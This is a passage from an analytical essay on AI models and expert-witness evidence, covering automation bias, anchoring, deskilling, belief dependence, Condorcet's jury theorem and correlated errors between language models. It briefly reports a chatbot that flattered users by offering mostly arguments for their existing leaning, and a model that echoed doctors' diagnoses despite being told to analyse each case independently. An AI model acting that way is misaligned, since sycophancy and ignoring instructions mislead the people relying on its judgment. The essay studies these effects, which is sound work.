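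Very experienced radiologists thus got more than half of these images wrong, although they rated most images correctly when the suggestion did not mislead them. The researchers had deliberately built the radiologists' trust in the suggestions first, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a lot, so the figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic. But an expert witness who has used a reliable model for a year has had an experience similar to those first ten mammograms, and would have little reason to expect an error.

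### Forming a view first

One possible remedy is for experts to form a provisional view before consulting the model. Balisagar recommends this as protection against what psychologists call *anchoring*, the influence of a first figure or draft on later judgment. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for discussing diagnoses. Twenty-seven of the doctors saw the model's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 wrote down their answers first, then saw the model's analysis and could revise.

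The doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The three-point gap in final scores could easily be chance, since the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be chance.

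This is weaker evidence against forming one's own view first than it seems, because the model scored close to 90% by itself, so being pulled towards it usually helped. In the Pakistani trial, where some recommendations were deliberately wrong, the same pull would have hurt. An expert cannot know in advance whether it will help or hurt. Writing the answer down first also left a record, from which Everett and colleagues found that the model's input improved scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of the own-view-first cases and worsened them in 8%. A court could use a similar record to see what a model had changed in an expert's opinion.

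The trial also exposed a problem with asking for a second opinion. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Yet Everett and colleagues found that, in a sample of cases where the model had those answers, its list of likely diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. An expert who settles on 70 dollars and then asks the model to check that figure may therefore get much of their own opinion back. It is safer to write the figure down, keep it out of the prompt, and ask the model for a separate estimate.

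### When the model only does the writing

Asking a model to draft a report from the expert's own view may not avoid these problems, because writing with a model can change what people think. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, built on the early model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey moved the same way. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran experiments on more societal issues with more than 2,500 people. Most participants did not notice the slant, and warning them did not remove the effect.

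These were members of the public, and many may have had no firm opinion on what they were writing about. An economist with twenty years in energy markets would probably move less. Still, a damages report involves many small choices, such as how much space to give a possible fall in demand, and an expert who accepts a model's draft accepts most of them. An economist could begin with 70 dollars, read a persuasive chapter about tight supply, and come to feel that 74 is fairer. Nobody seems to have tested this on expert witnesses. Economists who write down the price and their main reasons before asking for a draft can at least see whether their view has changed and ask themselves why.

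### Whether skill survives

These experiments all lasted hours, but Mrs Justice Smith warned about judgment eroding over years. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots for the doctor. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

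The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The study covered 1,443 examinations, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Zhou points out that the patients in the two periods differed, perhaps in ways that the researchers could not adjust for, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found did not change.

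A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they stopped, which was not reliably different from the starting figure. For the experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

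Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of attention may fade once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but with 13 doctors the trial could have missed a modest effect. Six of them did worse at the end than at the start, and five did better. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring.

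Expert witnesses who use a model in every case are more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, because they never stop using it. They also get much less feedback than doctors do. A laboratory can usually tell a doctor within days or weeks whether a growth was an adenoma, but an economist has to wait years to learn whether a ten-year oil forecast was right. An economist worried about losing skill could estimate the price without a model in, say, one case out of five.

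## What agreement between experts is worth

A tribunal that receives two reports with the same oil price has to decide how much more confident to be than if it had only one. That depends on how often the two experts would both be wrong. The arithmetic is easiest for a yes-or-no question, such as whether oil will average more than 72 dollars a barrel over the ten years.

### Multiplying the odds

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. Under Bayes' theorem, the tribunal updates its odds by multiplying them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

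Suppose each expert gets 80% of such questions right, whichever answer is true, as in the example that went with Dellsén's proof. One expert's yes then multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the two experts' errors are independent, a yes from both multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 = 16, which takes a tribunal from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour.

If both experts repeat one model that is right 80% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds by 4, the same as a single report. The sceptical tribunal, which started at odds of 1 to 4, only reaches even odds.

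Experts who share a model will seldom follow it every time. Suppose they both repeat it on half the questions and work separately on the other half:

Both right: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72

Both wrong: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

Agreement now multiplies the odds by 0.72/0.12 = 6, much closer to the 4 from one expert than to the 16 from two independent experts. Five in six of the experts' joint mistakes (0.10 of the 0.12) come from the half of the questions on which they copied. Copying on even one question in ten would lower the multiplier from 16 to about 12.

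| Share of questions on which both repeat the model | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Confidence from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 4% | 16 | 94% |
| One in ten | 65.6% | 5.6% | 11.7 | 92% |
| Half | 72% | 12% | 6 | 86% |
| All | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

In this example, the share in the first column is also the *error correlation* (ρ), which measures how strongly two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions.

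If only one expert had used the model, and the other's mistakes were unrelated to it, their agreement would still multiply the odds by 16. Their agreement is worth less only because both used the same model.

The gap in reliability between independent and copied agreement can be larger when experts give a figure instead of a yes or no. Suppose there are eleven equally likely price bands, each expert is right 80% of the time, and an expert who is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the ten wrong bands. Two independent experts will rarely pick the same wrong band, so when they agree they are right more than 99% of the time, while two who copied the same model are right 80% of the time. Real forecasting errors cluster near the truth, so 99% is too high, but a close match between two prices is either very good evidence or a sign of a common source, and the reports alone may not show which.

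### Gurus and reflectors

Philosophers call the same problem *belief dependence*, where one person's belief is explained, wholly or partly, by another's belief or by a source they share. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between specialists who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many are on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a second or a thousandth follower gives the layperson no further reason to believe what the guru believes.

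Goldman then generalises this. Call the first expert X, the second Y and the claim *H*. Once the layperson knows that X believes *H*, learning that Y does too multiplies the odds by

P(Y believes *H* | X believes it and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H* | X believes it and *H* is false).

If Y is a blind follower, the numerator and denominator are both 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if Y accepts 40% of the guru's claims and is no more likely to accept the true ones than the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

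Expert Y's agreement with expert X supports X's view only if Y was more likely to agree when X was right than when X was wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the same conclusion without relying on X, for example by running a separate experiment. Or Y may start from X's reasons, consider objections that X never thought of, and agree after answering them.

If the model takes the place of X, the claimant's expert, who copied 74 dollars, is a non-discriminating reflector. The respondent's expert followed Goldman's second route, and the value of that expert's agreement depends on how many wrong answers the checking would have stopped. Suppose the expert never rejects a right answer and catches half the wrong ones. The expert's acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1/0.5 = 2. The model's answer multiplies them by 4, so the two together multiply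 the odds by 8, and a tribunal that began with even odds is 89% confident. The acceptance of an expert who catches only one wrong answer in ten multiplies the odds by only 1.1. To be worth as much as a second independent expert, the checker would have to catch three out of four wrong answers.

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives some idea of how much human checking achieves. If all the radiologists' mistakes repeated the AI's suggestion, inexperienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones, roughly 80% of the time, so their agreement was no evidence that a suggestion was right. Under the same assumption, agreement from very experienced radiologists raised the odds that a suggestion was right by a factor of about 1.5. Some of the mistakes probably differed from the AI's, so these figures slightly understate the value of agreement.

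If two experts each independently catch half the model's errors, a wrong answer survives both checks in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of cases. Their joint acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.8/0.05 = 16, as much as agreement between two experts who never saw a model. If they miss the same errors, it multiplies the odds by only 8. The respondent's expert checked the forecasts on the model's list, and another expert who did the same would have missed the same omissions. For two checks to count separately, the experts need to check in different ways.

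### Vouching for the source

In a 2006 reply, David Coady rejects Goldman's conclusion that reflectors add nothing. His argument, as Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, starts from the fact that laypeople are usually unsure how reliable an expert is. Suppose you hear a weather forecaster predict a cold day, then learn that several sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe the prediction. Even if they know nothing about weather and are simply repeating what they heard, they may be good judges of forecasters, so their trust gives you a reason to trust the forecast more.

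The same could be true of an expert's choice of model. Suppose a tribunal thinks a model is equally likely to be good at a certain kind of question, with 90% right answers, or useless, with 50%. Without other evidence, the tribunal should have 70% confidence in the model's answer. Suppose also that the expert would adopt a good model 80% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time. Once the tribunal learns that the expert adopted this model, the chance that it is a good one rises to 80%, and confidence in its answer rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. The second expert's choice might raise it further, but no number of endorsements could raise it past 90%, because they add evidence about the model but not about oil.

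Coady is right about the forecaster, whose record the neighbours have watched for years. His reply is weaker when a model has no such record, or when an expert uses it only because the firm pays for it.

Jennifer Lackey defends dependent experts on broader grounds. *Introduction* (Christensen and Lackey, 2013) describes her chapter in the same book as targeting the assumption that several equally competent people count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. Lackey distinguishes two ways of depending on a source. Someone who depends on it autonomously assesses its reliability, watches for reasons to doubt it, and compares its claims with their own background knowledge. Someone who depends on it non-autonomously just repeats what it says. In Lackey's view, an autonomous believer adds support even if the belief rests completely on the source, because that person would have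 balked at a bad claim. A non-autonomous believer adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to the person's irrationality, which means they were never an equally competent judge.

On this account, of the two experts, only the respondent's counts. That matches the courts' distinction between adopting an opinion and acting as a conduit for it. The account leaves open how much the respondent's expert counts for, and whether a hundred experts who checked the model equally carefully would count for a hundred times as much.

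### A million people with one method

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, answers with a story about people who can tell the sex of a chicken. Dawn watches its head movements, and millions of others watch its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a particular chicken female, while the millions judge it male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should think the two sexes equally likely. Without Dawn's judgment, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or a million people had watched the strut.

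These people are rational and have good evidence for their method. None of them copied anybody, and they may never have met. Yet their opinions together are worth only as much as one, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree. Barnett builds an account on this, in which one belief depends completely on another if knowing the second would have let you be certain of the first in advance. Two beliefs are completely independent if learning one tells you nothing about the other, whether you suppose the claim true or suppose it false.

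Barnett accepts Lackey's point that a careful checker can add support, but argues that the support comes from the chance that the checker would have disagreed. A student who double-checks every stolen exam answer but has never changed one adds no more support than a student who copies blindly. An expert who wants to show that their checking adds support could therefore count the model's answers they rejected. If the count is zero after fifty cases, either the model is excellent or the checking is ineffective.

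The account also covers Coady's endorsements. If a student vets a classmate, finds her reliable, and then falls ill and misses the exam, the vetting is still a reason to trust the classmate's answers. The student would have added nothing to that reason by turning up and copying them. Similarly, a tribunal can give an expert credit for testing a model without treating the expert's matching price as a second forecast.

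On Barnett's account, how much an opinion adds depends on what the person weighing it knows. A tribunal that doesn't know the experts used the same model may reasonably multiply the odds by 16. Once it finds out, it should multiply by a smaller number, even though neither report has changed. This is a strong reason for experts to disclose which model they used, even when they did nothing wrong in using it.

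Dependence can also make agreement worth more. Barnett describes two reliable students with complementary skills who almost never make mistakes in the same area. At the extreme, two experts who are each right 80% of the time and never wrong together will agree on 60% of questions, and will always be right when they agree. A model that made mistakes in different areas from the expert would be a more useful check than a second expert from the same university, but only if someone could establish where the model makes mistakes.

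The exact figures need some caution. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, find that even simple cases contradict common assumptions about the value of independence, so intuition is a poor guide. They also argue that the probabilistic method in its current form cannot scale up to ordinary real situations. A tribunal will never know exactly what share of a model's errors an expert catches, but it can recognise that the share matters and ask about it.

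### Condorcet's theorem and shared causes

The best-known argument for consulting many people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. His *jury theorem* concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their opinions are independent given which option is correct, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. With members who are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2% in a group of five, and 98.8% in a group of eleven.

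Good experts' opinions are always related, because the truth influences all of them. The independence condition in Condorcet's theorem requires that they have no other influence in common.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, argue that independence is rarely realistic. Suppose sunny weather makes every juror in a trial think better of the defendant. If the defendant is guilty, one juror's mistaken vote to acquit is evidence that the day is sunny, so the next juror is more likely to make the same mistake. The weather affects all their votes, even though the jurors never influence each other. Goldman similarly observes that specialists commonly take ideas from the same third expert even if they never read one another.

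Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore treat the shared circumstances as part of the problem the group faces. A problem is easy if the evidence points most people to the right answer and hard if the evidence misleads them, as when a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that has given a rare false negative. In their version of the theorem, each member has some chance *p* of being right on an easy problem and 1 − *p* on a hard one. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy.

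If 90% of problems are easy and *p* is 80%, one expert is right 74% of the time, a majority of three is right about 82% of the time, and accuracy levels off at 90% as the group grows. A larger group cancels out individual slips but not the effect of a misleading source that everyone relies on.

With slightly different numbers, a large group can be right less often than a single expert. Suppose only 60% of problems are easy, and each expert is right 90% of the time on those and 40% of the time on the rest. One expert is then right 70% of the time and the majority of three is right 72% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only 60% of the time. On the hard problems, one expert still has a 40% chance of being right despite the misleading evidence, while the majority of a large group is almost always wrong.

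Experts who consult the same AI model have one more influence in common. The questions the model gets wrong become hard for all of them, including questions they would have found easy on their own. If its wrong answers mislead most of the group, adding members cannot make the group right more often than the model is. The experts already shared published forecasts, but the model may also replace influences that differed between them, such as an old colleague's advice or an unfashionable book. The errors from those separate influences tended to cancel out.

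### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners agreed on a wrong answer in this way in 2004, without using a language model. On 11 March, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*. Spanish police recovered fingerprints from a bag of detonators and sent them to the FBI, which searched its database for a match.

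*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, describes what followed. On 19 March the FBI laboratory identified one print as belonging to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Spanish police sent a negative report on the match on 13 April, and the two sides met in Madrid on 21 April. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield went free the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

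By then several examiners had agreed on the wrong man. One of them was a defence expert, according to a presentation on the case by Gische, an FBI examiner. This expert's agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The expert had good reason to look for a mistake, but independence from the prosecution did not make the expert's errors independent of the other examiners' errors, because they were all looking at the same two prints.

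The first cause the Inspector General lists is the unusual similarity of the prints. This was partly because a database search picks out the prints that look most like the one from the crime scene, which makes it more likely than ordinary detective work to find an innocent person with a similar print. The Inspector General did not think that excessive faith in the search technology had contributed, so automation bias probably doesn't explain the error. The system gave every examiner the same very misleading comparison, and the examiners then misjudged it themselves.

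The second cause was circular reasoning. Once examiners had seen Mayfield's print, it influenced what they saw in the blurrier one from the bag. Some of the features they relied on had no counterpart in Daoud's finger. They also put too much weight on tiny details and explained away differences. When the Spanish police disagreed, the laboratory did not properly re-examine the print. In Barnett's terms, that disagreement should have carried great weight, since it was much more surprising than another agreement from someone who already knew the FBI's conclusion.

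An international panel that reviewed the error recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. Five years after the Inspector General's recommendations, the FBI laboratory had adopted it in certain cases, including those with a single identification like Mayfield's, according to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*. Blind verification keeps the first examiner's conclusion from influencing the second, but similar prints could still mislead both. Similarly, two economists who consult the same model without telling each other could both be misled by it.

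### How many opinions there really are

For estimates that a tribunal averages, such as oil prices, there is a formula for how many fully independent opinions a group is worth. Suppose *n* experts make errors of the same typical size, with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The variance of their average, a measure of how far off it tends to be, is

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

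The 1 in the bracket comes from each expert's own error, and (*n* − 1)ρ comes from the errors that expert shares with the others. The average of *m* fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the *effective number of opinions*:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 this is *n*, and with ρ = 1 it is always 1. With ρ = 0.5, two experts are worth 1.33 opinions and ten are worth 1.82. Adding more experts never raises the number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. For the correlation of 0.77 that models from three companies showed on forecasting questions, the limit is 1.3.

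The formula also shows how much a shared model must improve each expert's accuracy to make up for the lost independence. Suppose two independent experts each typically miss the oil price by 10 dollars. Their average typically misses by 7.1 dollars. If sharing a model raises ρ to 0.77, the average will stay as accurate only if the model cuts each expert's typical miss by about a quarter, to about 7.5 dollars. Some models may well do that on some questions.

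The formula does not work for votes, because the majority's accuracy depends on how errors are distributed across the whole group as well as on ρ. For example, if three experts are each right 80% of the time and the correlation between every pair is 0.5, they are worth 1.5 opinions by the formula. If exactly one expert is wrong on 24% of questions and all three are wrong on 12%, the majority is right 88% of the time. If instead exactly two are wrong on 24% of questions and all three on 4%, the majority is right 72% of the time, which is worse than asking one expert.

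### The case for sharing a good model

Experts who share a model lose some independence, but a good enough model can outweigh that loss. If three independent experts are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three follow a model that is right 90% of the time, they do slightly better and probably finish sooner.

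When the experts follow the model, the tribunal can no longer use disagreement between them to tell which cases need more scrutiny. The independent experts are unanimous in 52% of cases, and then they are right 98.5% of the time. In the other 48% they split two to one, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, so a split is a reason to ask more questions or call for more evidence. The experts who follow the model are unanimous in every case, including the one in ten where they are all wrong.

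This difference is worth more than the 0.4 points that the model gains. Siding with the majority would get the tribunal 80% of the split cases right. If it investigates those cases further and gets more than 81% right, using independent experts is more accurate than using the model. If it gets 95% right, its overall accuracy is nearly 97%. This advantage depends on the tribunal having the time and ability to investigate, so a patient who needs a decision this afternoon may be better off with the model.

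A group can be more accurate and still disagree often enough to be informative if it combines the model's vote with those of two experts who have not seen its answer. If their errors are unrelated to the model's, the majority is right when the model is right and at least one expert agrees (0.9 × 0.96 = 86.4%), or when the model is wrong and both experts are right (0.1 × 0.64 = 6.4%). The total is 92.8%, better than either the three experts or the model alone. The gain shrinks if the experts look at the model's answer before they vote.

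## Whether experts who share models share errors

Two experts who copy every answer from one model share all its errors. Real experts may use different models, check some answers and ignore others, so a tribunal needs to know how far their errors are likely to overlap. The usual worry is *homogenisation*, a narrowing of the range of opinions among people who use the same or similar models. Applied to expert evidence, the argument is that models make similar errors, experts absorb them, and the experts' own errors therefore become more alike. There is strong evidence that models make similar errors, and fair evidence that people absorb some of them. The weakest step is the conclusion that experts' errors become more alike, mainly because experts already had many errors in common.

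### Models make similar errors

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. One of their data sets held 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Two models that picked wrong options at random would choose the same one a third of the time, but the average pair did so 60% of the time. Some agreement above a third is to be expected, since many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer that people would also choose. Tempting answers can hardly explain the most extreme case, in which models from Google and a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

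Stronger models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs for which the researchers already had a trusted verdict. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

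That multiple is large partly because the errors are rare. If two models are each wrong on 8% of pairs, both would be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The effective number of opinions is a steadier measure. It is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 for the three models, and about 2/(1 + 0.56) = 1.3 for any two of them. If the claimant's expert copied Claude and the respondent's expert copied GPT, the tribunal would have the equivalent of about 1.3 independent opinions.

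Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of questions, whereas nine independent models of the same ability would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

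By the same measure, samples of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, which is better than the models but well short of ten. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. A model was therefore counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with that majority.

Forecasting is closer to the work of a damages expert. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, found a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors on questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. By the formula, the three models are worth 1.18 independent opinions. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Some events were old enough that their outcomes could have been in the models' training data, but leaving out the suspicious questions only changed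 the correlation to 0.78. Newer models have replaced all three and may forecast better, but the results from 2026 models give little reason to expect their remaining errors to be less alike.

The highest figure needs the most caution. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks between February and November 2026. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models worth about 1.03 independent ones. But when all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, they all chose Buy 97% of the time. Models that nearly always choose Buy will nearly always be wrong together when a stock falls. The correlation therefore reflects a shared optimism, and the models' errors might be much less correlated on questions that did not trigger it.

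### Why another company's model may help little

An expert who switches to Claude because the other side used ChatGPT may make the two opinions only slightly more independent. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. A typical increase in one model's accuracy raised the rate of shared wrong answers by about 5.5 points. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for seven models in 64 simulated market situations. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

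In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

Models may share errors partly because companies train them on overlapping data. Another possible reason is that better models no longer make the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors fall on the same hard questions. Hossain and colleagues tested this second explanation by adjusting for how difficult each question was for a group of smaller models, and the correlation between leading models barely changed on their main data set. They also tested whether training by reward was responsible, but when they trained three small models this way, the correlation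 fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Nobody has yet explained the cause well, so it is hard for an expert to choose a model that will make different errors.

A weaker model is more likely to make independent errors. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Adding five of these to the six leading models raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed group's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok. An expert who switched to a small model for independence would usually lose accuracy.

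### How much experts absorb

A model's error can reach a tribunal only if an expert accepts it. The radiologists and Pakistani doctors in the experiments on wrong AI advice accepted many errors, but people in other studies rejected more. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test with reviewers of default judgments, which are rulings against people who have not responded to a claim. Reviewers must check that the claim meets each legal requirement. Those with an AI assistant accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

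People may even give a model too little weight. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed ChatBench, a dataset on people working with chatbots. AI help raised their accuracy by 21 points, but they gave its information only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have given.

Bennouna also describes how experts can err by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an economist has read a published forecast of 76 dollars a barrel and then asks a model, which gives 75 because it learned from the same forecast. An economist who forgets the overlap counts the forecast twice and becomes too confident in it. Bennouna shows that a more capable model can make such a person less accurate. Giving the model too little weight can partly offset the double counting, so training experts to trust models more might make the problem worse.

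*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether chatbot advice brings ordinary people's decisions closer together. The experiment gave 1,500 participants a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting a share price. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similar people without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the groups to move apart.

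This convergence weakens the case that sycophancy will keep opposing experts apart. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic reduced the convergence, but still did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot. However, the participants had no client, and an expert who asks for the best case for a high price is doing more than revealing an opinion to the chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the convergence was towards the correct answer.

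Spiro tested whether skilled forecasters had absorbed models' answers. He compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with its forecasts in early 2023, using 179 questions that were open at the launch. Both the crowd and the models tend to move towards the truth, so he separated movement towards the models' answers from movement towards what eventually happened. After that adjustment, the crowd had moved 2.3% of the distance towards the models' forecasts, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 7.3%.

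This is a weak test. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and he calculates that about 500 questions would be needed. ChatGPT was about two months old at the later reading, and the models Spiro used did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters also had less reason than most people to defer to a model, since their average squared error was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161 (lower is better). Their independence in early 2023 is weak evidence about a damages expert in 2026 who uses a model every day.

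There is little evidence about working professionals. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examines financial analysts' reports after the data company FactSet added generative AI to its platform, and compares them with reports by people on other platforms. The FactSet users' reports became richer, but their decisions did not uniformly improve. The result depended on their workload and how much information they could process. Busy analysts may repeat what the tool supplies, but longer reports could also make the important facts harder to find.

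### Whether experts' errors become more alike

Absorbing a model's errors does not have to make experts more alike, because the absorbed errors replace some that the experts already shared.

A simple calculation shows how the links combine. Suppose that two experts and their models are all equally accurate, and that each expert takes the model's answer on a share *s* of questions, chosen at random. Let *r* be the error correlation between the two models (1 if they are the same), *g* the correlation between a model's errors and an expert's own, and *h* the correlation between the two experts' own errors. Then the experts' final answers have an error correlation of

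ρ = *s*²*r* + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*g* + (1 − *s*)²*h*.

The terms cover questions where both experts use a model, where only one does, and where neither does. The table sets *h* at 0.2, the middle of the usual range for human forecasters. "Overlap" means that the model's errors are as closely related to the experts' errors as the experts' errors are to each other (*g* = 0.2).

| Share of answers each expert takes from a model | Same model, no overlap | Same model, overlap | Two companies' models (*r* = 0.56), overlap |
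|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One in five | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| One in three | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Light use of a shared model can make experts' errors slightly less alike, provided the model's errors are unrelated to theirs. Heavy use makes their errors more alike, because the model's errors then outweigh the experts' own. An expert who used a model on only a third of questions would add little to the overall correlation between experts' errors, but the disputed question might be in that third.

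The most direct experimental test found that errors overlapped less among people who used AI. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to judge from scans whether a growth in the lung was cancerous. Each trainee then judged 30 scans. Some had help from an AI system that gave a probability of cancer and was right on 25 of the 30. For every mistake, He and colleagues counted how many others in the same group of 84 had also made it. The average was 47.1 among trainees who never had AI and 25.7 among those who had it only while judging the scans.

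Some of that drop is automatic, because people who make fewer mistakes will share fewer. If each group's mistakes had been spread evenly over the scans, the averages would have been about 27 without AI and 20 with it. The actual averages were about 76% higher than that for the trainees without AI and about 26% higher for those with it. Most of the improvement therefore remains after this adjustment.

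He and colleagues also simulated votes by committees of three. Without AI, the committees were right 70.5% of the time, 5.1 points less than if their members' errors had been independent. With AI during the task, they were right 82.6% of the time, 2.3 points less than with independent errors. Trainees who saw the AI only in a workshop beforehand did slightly better individually than those without it, but their committees fell 6.4 points short of what independent errors would have given. The workshop seems to have taught them similar habits, as a textbook would.

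The trainees without AI had all heard the same lecture and seen the same ten example cases, which may be why their mistakes were so similar. The AI system had learned from more than 40,000 patients with lab-confirmed diagnoses, so it had a separate source of information. Trainees who had AI help only during the task rejected two thirds of its wrong calls and 23% of its right ones, so a trainee's acceptance multiplied the odds that a call was right by about 0.77/0.33 = 2.3.

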